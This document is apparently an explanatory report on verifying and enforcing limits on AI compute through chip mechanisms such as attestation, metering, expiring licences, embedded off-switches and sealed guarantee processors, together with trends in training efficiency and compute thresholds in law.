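| FlexHEG | A second processor and a tamper-resistant case | Records or blocks whatever the current rules specify | Several parties sign changes to the rules | The device erases its keys and may destroy the chip |

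These designs exist mainly on paper, although AI chips on sale today already contain some of the parts.

### What current chips can prove

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without exposing its data to anyone else on the machine, even the administrator. Attestation lets a remote customer check which program is running. Cloud companies offer this to customers who want to rent a computer without having to trust its owner. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) lists some more familiar related technologies, such as the hardware that stops unauthorised apps from being installed on an iPhone.

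Nvidia's version for AI chips, Confidential Computing, is available on the H100. It combines attestation with built-in hardware that encrypts data passing between the chip and its host computer. In principle, a developer could use these features to prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, without handing over the model.

A trusted execution environment can prove only what ran inside it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a developer can run other software outside the environment. The technology can therefore help an honest developer show what it did, but it can't stop a dishonest one from doing something else.

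These mechanisms also have to work across many chips to be useful for large training runs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early version of Nvidia's software that covered one server at most. A year later, Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described support for several GPUs as missing, but it relied on a 2025 report. In January 2026, Nvidia had already presented its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which it says protects data across all 72 of the rack's GPUs and the links between them. A training run on 20,000 chips would fill about 280 such racks, so the racks would also need a secure way to verify one another.

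### Counting operations

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power use, which help engineers diagnose slow programs. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering, but also the weakest, because the owner can access them through the firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger version with the counter in a protected part of the chip. The chip signs each reading with its private key, so an auditor can check that the reading is genuine.

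A genuine reading from one chip is still not very informative about a model trained on thousands. A developer could claim that 80% of a data centre's work was inference when all of it was training, or present one long training run as several short ones. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne want each chip to have a trusted device that keeps a list of all the chips whose work could have contributed to the data it holds:

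1. When a chip starts up with an empty memory, its device creates a new identity for the session and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the device attaches its whole list of sources and their counts.
3. The receiving device adds any sources that are new to it. If a source is already on its list, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
4. To find the total for a finished model, an auditor adds up the counts on the list.

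The list prevents double counting by keeping a separate entry for each chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the total is 3,000. Even for a million chips, the list would take only about 30 megabytes, while AI chips routinely exchange gigabytes.

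A developer could still cheat by saving a half-trained model and loading it into another cluster as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require large amounts of outside data to be audited or held for a set time before a cluster could use it. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and the wait three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which would add 27 months. That would be a serious delay in a fast-moving field, but honest developers would have to get audits for a lot of ordinary data.

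### Licences that run out

Offline licensing makes a chip's full performance depend on a licence that the owner has to renew. The owner can carry the licence to the chip on a storage device, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. This also works against smuggling, because a stolen chip stops by itself when the regulator sends no new licence, without anyone having to find it.

Ansari reports that under a 2024 scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, a GPU would drop to 1% of its computing performance when its licence expired. Intel has sold a similar system, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features already built into their processors.

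Ten thousand H100s limited to 1% of their capacity for lack of licences would still do the work of about 100, which at peak 16-bit speed could complete 10²³ operations in less than two weeks. Biden's order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at that number of operations. A regulator worried about specialised biological models would want unlicensed chips to stop altogether.

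A licence can run for a fixed time or for a fixed amount of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of operations, with a national regulator or a treaty body setting the quotas. For example, a licence for 5 × 10²¹ operations would keep one H100 running at full speed for about 29 days, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations would use up 20,000 such licences. The regulator would know that someone had requested 20,000 licences, but not whether the chips were training one large model or answering millions of users.

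The quickest way to introduce licences is through firmware. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they can verify their firmware, reject older versions of it, and have secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. If a chip accepted older versions, its owner could reinstall firmware that predates the licence check. All three features are fairly common, and public documents suggest that the H100 has them.

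Firmware licensing relies on a single check, so an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip. According to the paper, physical attacks would probably need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This gives some protection against smugglers but less against a government.

### Ten thousand small off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) tries to remove this weak point by scattering thousands of independent licence checks across the chip. Each check sits in a small circuit called a security block, which also does a simple but essential job, such as routing data left or right. Without a valid licence, the block stops doing that job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

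Every block keeps an allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. To raise it, the block produces a random number and sends it through the chip's owner to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits, and then adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit. As in attestation, the random number keeps the owner from reusing an old reply. The chip holds only public keys in this design, so it contains no secret to steal.

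Most of a block's circuits check signatures. A compact design for this needs about 9,000 logic gates, at roughly four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. The share of an H100 is then

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors / 80 billion transistors = 0.5%.

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is a tight budget, because protection against the attacks that smartcard makers face would take up more space. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would fill a noticeable 5% of the chip. A designer could bring the share back to 0.5% by using only 1,000 of the larger blocks.

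Attackers in computer security usually need to succeed only once, but the large number of blocks makes a stolen chip harder to use. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding logic, and then do the same to the next chip. Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Stopping a government that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious goal, and Petrie suggests mixing several types of block so that one unexpected weakness doesn't expose them all.

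The authoriser's private keys create a new danger. If the authoriser lost every copy, all the chips would stop permanently, and if a thief copied the keys, the licences would be worthless. Petrie recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign. Licences should also last for days, so that a broken internet connection doesn't shut down a data centre. A design flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work, and a software update couldn't fix it because the blocks are hardware.

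### Limiting how many chips work together

Frontier training needs thousands of chips with fast links, so a regulator could restrict the links rather than the individual chips. In the fixed set design, the manufacturer assembles chips into pods. Chips exchange data at full speed within their pod but only slowly with anything outside it. According to Ansari, the US Bureau of Industry and Security once asked for comments on a limit of one gigabyte a second for communication outside the pod. The H100's fast links carry 900 gigabytes a second.

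A fixed group is awkward because AI chips in large clusters break down fairly often, and the protection that keeps out unauthorised chips also keeps out replacements. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more adaptable version that caps how many other chips each chip can connect to. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks the identities of its neighbours before exchanging data. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can change the cap. If the regulator lowers it, the chips cut some of their connections at the next check.

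Deciding where to put the limit is hard. The software that manages a cluster can monitor all of it, but the owner controls that software. A chip or network switch is harder to tamper with but can detect only the devices directly connected to it, so it can't determine whether it belongs to a cluster of 100 or 100,000.

Encryption offers a way around this. If chips encrypt everything they send, only chips that have received the right keys can join the job, and whoever hands out the keys knows how many there are. Petrie and Aarne estimate the effort at about 75 operations per byte. For an H100's fast links that comes to

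900 billion bytes per second × 75 / 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 3%

of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits could reduce the burden, and companies have their own reason to want them, because encrypted links also make it harder to steal a model.

Of the four designs, the fixed set looks the most exposed to changes in how developers train models. Researchers are getting better at training over slow connections between many sites, which a limit on fast links can't prevent. A few compromised chips might also be enough to connect several pods, whereas an attacker would have to defeat an off-switch on each chip separately.

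### A second processor in a sealed case

The first three designs each enforce one kind of rule, whereas FlexHEG is meant to enforce rules that nobody has written yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small "guarantee processor" that all data entering or leaving would pass through. The processor could count operations, confirm a rough location, or allow a model to run only on approved machines with its safeguards in place.

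To check a job, the guarantee processor needs a record of what the AI chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers declare each step, such as multiplying one block of numbers by another. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the steps and compare the results. Nvidia's Blackwell chips contain 192 large computing units, so a guarantee processor would need roughly 1/192 of the chip's power to double-check one unit at a time. After checking, the guarantee processor would issue a signed certificate, for instance that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model.

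Such a processor may be easiest to put on the network card, which connects each server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards to keep customers' programs apart. Cards are also replaceable, so a regulator or a group of states could add the processor to existing servers without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its chips. An owner could separate an added card from the chip more easily than remove a circuit built into the chip, so the sealed case becomes more important.

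The case must work under conditions that most security hardware never faces. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the walls must let air or cooling liquid through but keep tools out. Sensors in the walls would detect a breach and erase the keys. A device could also be set to destroy its AI chip, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The sensors would need a battery to keep working when somebody unplugs the machine. Putting many chips in one case simplifies the design, but if one chip breaks, the owner may have to either give it up or open the case.

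In Petrie and colleagues' plan, the mechanism that destroys a chip would be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could still block the chip. For example, it might require new firmware every three months, partly to close security holes, and stop the chip if the owner didn't install it.

Even a perfect FlexHEG could not detect whether someone using a model to find weaknesses in a computer system meant to repair them or exploit them, because the calculations are the same. FlexHEGs would also have no effect on chips that do not have them.

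### How close are these designs to working?

Ansari reviewed the literature and rated the feasibility of 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale, using the more cautious judgement where sources disagreed. The table shows the ratings for the on-chip mechanisms.

| Rating | Meaning | On-chip mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | None (the mechanisms at this level include physical inspections and cloud billing records) |
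| Near-term | Engineers still have work to do, but no basic research | Commercial attestation; location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Metering; proof of what a large workload did; FlexHEG; off-switches; hardware licences |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to a product | Limits on links between chips; training runs that several parties must sign |

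Ansari's main finding is that a treaty between rivals would depend most on metering, proof of training and enforcement in the hardware, which are among the least mature mechanisms. The mechanisms that work today mostly rely on a cooperative cloud company or a government with power over the owner, and a rival state doesn't have to provide either.

The ratings depend heavily on whom the licence has to stop. Petrie's estimate of one year for firmware licences and Ansari's "requires R&D" for hardware licences can both be right, because the firmware licence would stop an ordinary company, while the hardware licence has to withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip. A simple licence check might therefore be available much sooner than the table suggests, as long as it only has to stop ordinary companies.

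Few prototypes exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures how much power an AI chip uses. They also name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were using trusted execution environments to record how a developer trained a model. These projects test useful parts of the system, but they don't show that a guarantee processor can supervise a large training run or that a sealed case can keep out a determined owner.

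CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequately secure chips. Its authors expected another four years before enough of them were in use, according to Ansari. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total by a different route. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs, and then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work:

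(1 to 4) + (2.7 to 3.9) = 3.7 to 7.9 years.

If the chip designers started in January 2027, the changeover to chips with the new features would be complete between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. This estimate assumes that the world's stock of chips keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slowed, old chips without the features would stay important for longer.

Adding devices to existing data centres would be quicker. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report published by Oxford's AI governance researchers, suggests that serious efforts could make it possible to verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years. Its scheme combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a separate data centre that all sides have checked. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are also hopeful about devices that tap the network or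 measure power from outside the chip. But they expect that states could get around both on-chip and external devices until engineers have solved a long list of problems, and they would not rely on hardware alone.

### Preventing tampering or leaving evidence of it

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), the first FlexHEG proposal, called it essential that nobody could bypass the checks, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without making the device permanently useless. A year later, the engineers working on the idea were prepared to accept much weaker protection for some purposes.

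Researchers with physical access have broken comparable security features on commercial processors, and current AI chips were not designed to resist attacks by their owners. RAND's study, as quoted by Ansari, says the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Better protective cases exist. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest American security certification for such hardware, and found no public report that anyone had broken them. However, somebody broke an older IBM model, and Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best of today's cases.

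The cost of an attack per chip matters more than whether the attack is possible. At the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, 10,000 smuggled chips cost $310 million. If unlocking each one cost $3,000, the total would rise by only about a tenth, and most smugglers would pay. At $30,000 each, the total would nearly double. Petrie and Aarne say the unlocking cost is difficult to estimate, so the debate still lacks this figure.

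Tamper evidence is easier to achieve, because the device only has to show afterwards that somebody opened it. Seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use might be enough, and the device would probably not need a battery or a way to destroy itself. A skilled attacker may be able to open and reseal one case perfectly, but it is much harder to do this for a large share of the chips in a data centre without making a mistake or being noticed.

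This standard suits an owner who lets inspectors in and has something to lose from being caught, such as a cloud company under domestic law or a state that wants to stay in a treaty while secretly cheating. CNAS calls these settings covertly adversarial and recommends tamper evidence as a first step for them. Ansari compares it to nuclear inspections, where a state that interferes with the equipment can expect the inspectors to find out.

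Evidence of tampering is no use against a smuggler whose chips inspectors can't find, or a government that has already decided to leave a treaty. Against them, the chip has to stop working before the attacker gets through its case. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne consider evidence of tampering enough to confirm what somebody did with a chip, but say that a promise about future use needs a case that reacts to tampering.

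An especially capable state might try to plant a weakness during design or manufacture instead of attacking finished chips. The weakness would then be present in every chip from the production line. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against this and recommends several layers of checks. FlexHEG's designers would publish the guarantee processor's plans and let experts take random samples apart to check that they match.

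### Who holds the off-switch?

Whoever issues the licences can shut down another country's AI chips by letting their licences expire. Today the issuer would most likely be the United States or an American company. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such schemes, can't switch off anyone's reactor. China's complaint about alleged backdoors in the H20 chip suggests that a real off-switch would be received badly, and Congress left kill switches out of the Chip Security Act.

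The usual answer is to divide the signing keys among several parties. Petrie and Aarne describe a guarantee processor that accepts new firmware only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Large changes might need more signatures than small ones, and the parties could agree to change the voting rules. If the parties were five states and k were 3, no state could impose a new restriction on the others by itself.

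Shared control works differently for licences, because chips stop when signatures are missing. If a licence needs k signatures out of n, the number of parties that can block it is

n − k + 1.

If all five states must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If three must sign, a shutdown takes three refusals. If one signature is enough, a shutdown takes five refusals, but a single friendly state can keep a rule-breaker's chips running. No choice of k protects fully against both blackmail and favouritism. FlexHEG's compulsory firmware updates raise the same problem, since states that blocked every update could eventually bring all the chips to a halt.

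States could avoid much of this by using the hardware only to verify claims. Petrie and colleagues argue that a chip that reports violations but can't block anything gives governments no new power to coerce one another. Baker and colleagues also urge caution about verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and want several parties to approve each enforcement action. But if the hardware only verified claims, a state could break the rules openly and keep using its chips. Even a strict off-switch wouldn't permanently bind the countries that make the chips, because they could start producing new ones without it.

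Importing countries may still accept some control if they would otherwise get no chips. CNAS suggests that the US government promise easier exports to companies that build in the security features, and O'Gara and colleagues think reliable mechanisms might at least keep export controls from spreading to more countries. A buyer in the Gulf might reasonably prefer a licensed chip to none, but a buyer in China has much less reason to agree, because it already has another supplier and its government distrusts American hardware.

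## Trend measurements: how much hardware a given AI capability needs

Even a perfect meter or licence could limit only how many operations a chip performs, and developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same capability. The rate of that decline largely determines how long a hardware limit stays effective. Researchers agree that the decline is fast, but their estimates of how much the operations needed for training fall each year range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of 60.

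### Growth in chips and training runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval four- to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish these figures, so there may have been larger runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that if the trend continued until 2030, training runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

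Developers achieved this growth by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year, but it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever, because they would take up an ever larger share of the world's chips.

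A better model doesn't always need a larger training run. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It chose a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems step by step.

### How researchers measure training efficiency

Training efficiency is the AI capability a developer gets from a given number of training operations. If it improves threefold in a year, a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train last year takes 3 × 10²⁵ now. Researchers can't observe the rate of improvement directly, so they estimate it in two main ways.

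One way to measure the trend is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and calculate how quickly the compute required fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this for many levels. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. With only a few models at each level, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for twelve months, the compute required would fall by a factor of 244 million.

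The other way is to fit a statistical model to many systems at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability score and assumes roughly that

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b,

where b stands for the quality of a developer's methods and data. The study puts k at 0.168 and finds that b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

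Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, compares these and other estimates, including a 2024 paper that Ho co-wrote. The ranges in the table include different kinds of interval.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute for a fixed ability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
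| MIRI | Slopes at many ability levels | 16-fold (median), about 60-fold (weighted average) | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's essay | Judgement based on all the evidence | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Ho acknowledges three weaknesses in the evidence. The 2024 paper wrongly assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which could have made its estimate several times too high or too low. Companies also tune their models for well-known tests, so scores may improve faster than real ability. Finally, there is little public data on post-training compute, although much of the recent progress has come from post-training. Ho would still bet on a rate of "several times per year", because quite different methods all give results consistent with it. The data don't seem to support a more precise estimate.

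### Would the gains continue under a limit?

These rates come from a period when developers were using more compute every year. A cap would end that growth, and some of the efficiency gains might end with it.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared small models trained with older and newer methods. They found that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an advantage over the older LSTM design that grows with the size of the training run. Ho reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ operations gives an advantage of over 20,000 times. Most of the measured progress may therefore come from a couple of old inventions that help more as runs get larger. A developer whose runs stopped growing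 would benefit much less from them.

The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ is an extrapolation to 100,000 times more compute. They also provide little evidence about better data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and used 3% of the training compute. But somebody has to train the larger model first. If a cap applies to only one country, its developers can still learn from foreign models. Under a worldwide cap, developers would eventually have no better model to learn from.

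*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. If compute is capped, capability then levels off however good the methods become. The paper adds that in a long shortage, researchers might turn to methods that suit small runs, as university researchers already do.

AI systems that do AI research could push the rate the other way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines whether they could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips. One condition is that each doubling of all the research done so far at least doubles efficiency. The paper estimates that it multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, which is barely enough, with an uncertainty range from well below 2 to far above it. A second condition, that AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly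 enough, looks easier to meet. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated combinations of assumptions, though the paper notes that this figure should not be read as a probability. It also finds that the rate of efficiency gain accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together.

### The cost of running a finished model

The price of using AI with a given capability has fallen faster than the training compute needed to reach that capability, by most estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched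 that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The decline is steepest for abilities that have just appeared, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. Other measurements vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites results from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

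A hardware regulator needs to know how many operations an answer takes. Price is only a rough guide because it also reflects cheaper chips, profit margins and investors' willingness to bear losses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models, that excludes hardware improvements. By that measure, the compute needed for a fixed score on the same science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand smuggled chips could produce roughly three times as many answers of the same quality each year as the year before, without new deliveries.

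New chips are also improving more at running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) than their raw speed suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, a difference that can't be seen by counting H100-equivalents.

### A cap of 10,000 chips

Suppose a rule limits a developer to 10,000 H100s. If the chips train one model for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform

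10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The cap keeps that number fixed, but better methods achieve more with each operation. The next table shows how much compute the same ability would have required with the starting year's methods. Its last column compares the capped developer with a rival that starts at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the size of the Grok 4 run, and increases its compute fivefold a year.

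| Time under the cap | Efficiency gain of 3× a year | Efficiency gain of 10× a year | Rival's advantage in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 17 times |
| 1 year | 9 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 83 times |
| 2 years | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | about 420 times |
| 3 years | 8 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ | about 2,100 times |

The capped developer matches the rival's starting position after about 2.6 years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one. The slower rate is probably the better guide for a strict worldwide cap, since some gains depend on training runs getting larger. The faster rate is more plausible if the developer can copy methods and distil models from uncapped rivals.

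To hold the developer to its original ability, the cap would have to keep shrinking. At the slower rate, it would have to fall from 10,000 chips to about 1,100 after two years and 370 after three. At the faster rate, it would be ten chips after three years, and inspectors would have to look for single servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly estimates that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

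If the cap counts chips rather than their total processing performance, the developer can get 2.3 times the performance from the same number of chips by replacing its H100s with B200s. It could also quadruple its total training compute without breaking the rule by training for a year instead of 90 days.

### The same gains help those with the most chips

The rival can use an efficiency gain too, so the last column of the table is the same at both rates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given ability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer reach a higher ability with the compute it already has. The largest investor usually reaches a dangerous ability first.

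Whether the leader's advantage stays important depends on how one measures performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose spending grows exponentially. Better chips and methods help both improve, but at different speeds. The gap eventually closes if the measure of performance has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100%. Without a ceiling, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. The length of the tasks a model can complete grows much faster than that, so the leader stays ahead on this measure.

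Two models can have similar scores on one measure and very different scores on another. Suppose one gets 99% of the steps in a task right and the other gets 99.9%. Their scores on a test of single steps differ by less than one percentage point, but on a 100-step task, if errors are independent, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. Under a common scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

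A cap on chips may therefore preserve an advantage in a contest where each side has to outdo the other, as between attackers and defenders of computer networks. But it only delays an ability that is dangerous once it reaches a certain level. Fogelson and colleagues don't claim to know which of these describes synthetic biology, which may be the most important case.

### From the frontier to a gaming card

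According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several public measures, including science questions and user ratings. The gap would probably be somewhat longer on private tests.

The models that run on these cards are much smaller than last year's frontier models, but developers have learned to get similar test performance from them. The parameters of the top open models take up about 1,000 gigabytes, according to *The Closing Window*, and a gaming card such as the RTX 4090 holds 24 gigabytes.

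Training on a gaming card is much further off. An RTX 4090 can do about 2 × 10²² eight-bit operations in a year at its peak rate, and perhaps half that in practice, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one card about 10,000 years. If training efficiency improved tenfold every year, then after four years one card could train an equally capable model in a year. If it improved threefold every year, reaching that point would take more than eight years. Nobody knows whether either rate would last that long, particularly for such small runs. *The Closing Window* treats training on a gaming card as the point at which governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

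### Training over ordinary internet links

A developer could also avoid a limit on cluster size by spreading a training run over many small sites. Communication makes this difficult, because the chips normally combine their corrections after every batch of data. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange involves 140 gigabytes. An H100's fast links could carry this in less than a fifth of a second, while an internet connection of one gigabit a second would take 19 minutes. With 100,000 batches, the exchanges alone would take about three and a half years over that connection.

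Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of batches before it shares its results. If the sites exchanged data only every 500 batches, the exchanges would take about 62 hours in total over the same connection. Between exchanges, the sites' copies of the model diverge, which can make the training less effective. In this simple version, each site also needs enough memory for the whole model.

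The Astral Codex Ten essay put the largest successful run of this kind at about 0.1% of frontier scale in July 2026. If Grok 4 represents the frontier, that run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is well below a limit of 10²⁶ but more than AlphaFold 2 needed.

*The Closing Window* suggests that regulators could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower their maximum size, internet providers could look for suspicious data traffic, and intelligence agencies could search for the operators. A memory limit seems the least intrusive, since the model has to fit in memory. Skilled operators could disguise their traffic, and a lower size limit would bring many more owners under supervision.

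### Training-compute thresholds in law

Legislation so far has mostly used two thresholds for training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order and the AI Diffusion Rule both used 10²⁶ operations, though neither threshold is still in force.

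Training runs have quickly outgrown the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The largest now likely exceed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶, with the number growing faster each year. One group of researchers, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. The Act allows changes to the threshold but has no formula for making them automatically.

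The computer thresholds of the 1990s went out of date in a similar way, but efficiency gains complicate AI thresholds. As training runs grow, the threshold has to rise or it will cover models that have become ordinary. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because abilities that once took 10²⁵ operations take less than 3 × 10²³ after two years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. A regulator who wants to supervise the frontier should therefore raise the threshold, while one who wants to contain a particular danger should lower it, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

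The EU and the United States both relied on developers to report their own compute, and neither had an independent technical way to check those figures.

### Four ways to stay below the line

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four techniques that may let a developer build a more capable model than its official training compute suggests:

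- Fine-tuning can make the total look too small if the law counts only the original training or treats the result as a new model.
- Model reuse transfers what one model has learned to another, for example by distillation. Usually only the second model's training appears in the count.
- Model expansion starts with a small trained model, adds parameters and continues training, so the developer doesn't have to begin again from nothing.
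- Extra computation at the time of use lets a finished model work on a question for longer, or try several answers and choose the best.

Better accounting could partly address the first three. A law could require developers to add up all the compute that went into a model and its ancestors. That is harder when an ancestor belongs to another company, which may not have disclosed how much it used. At DistilBERT's ratio, a model distilled with 3 × 10²⁴ operations could keep most of the ability of one that took 10²⁶, yet fall below even the EU threshold.

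Computation during use is a more basic problem because it comes after the training that the law measures. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's deep research, a tool for long investigations, which may outperform a system trained with 10²⁶ operations while remaining below that threshold itself. Adding the later computation to the total would make a model's legal status depend on how each customer uses it. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from thinking for a long time. This would be simple to apply, but most new models may soon meet that description.

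If a dangerous result takes a great deal of computation at the time of use, it may be possible only on large clusters, which regulators might already be monitoring. This advantage for regulators shrinks as the computation required falls.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

In 2024, the researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support them. Later events have strengthened the technical part of her argument. Some models became more capable by using more compute to answer each question, without a matching increase in training compute, and GPT-5 took less compute to train than the model it replaced.

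The main reply is that the risk of using a threshold depends on its purpose. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) calls for a careful analysis of costs and benefits before a threshold decides which models a company may release, but argues that there is much less harm in using one to decide who must register with the government. If a registration threshold is too low, some companies fill in unnecessary forms, and officials learn more about who is building what. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can test models well themselves.

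The reply is persuasive for registration, at least while the forms are short. But it doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, whose developers would never have to register. The efficiency estimates suggest that there will be more such models every year.

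## Case reports: robots, drones, vehicles and their sensors

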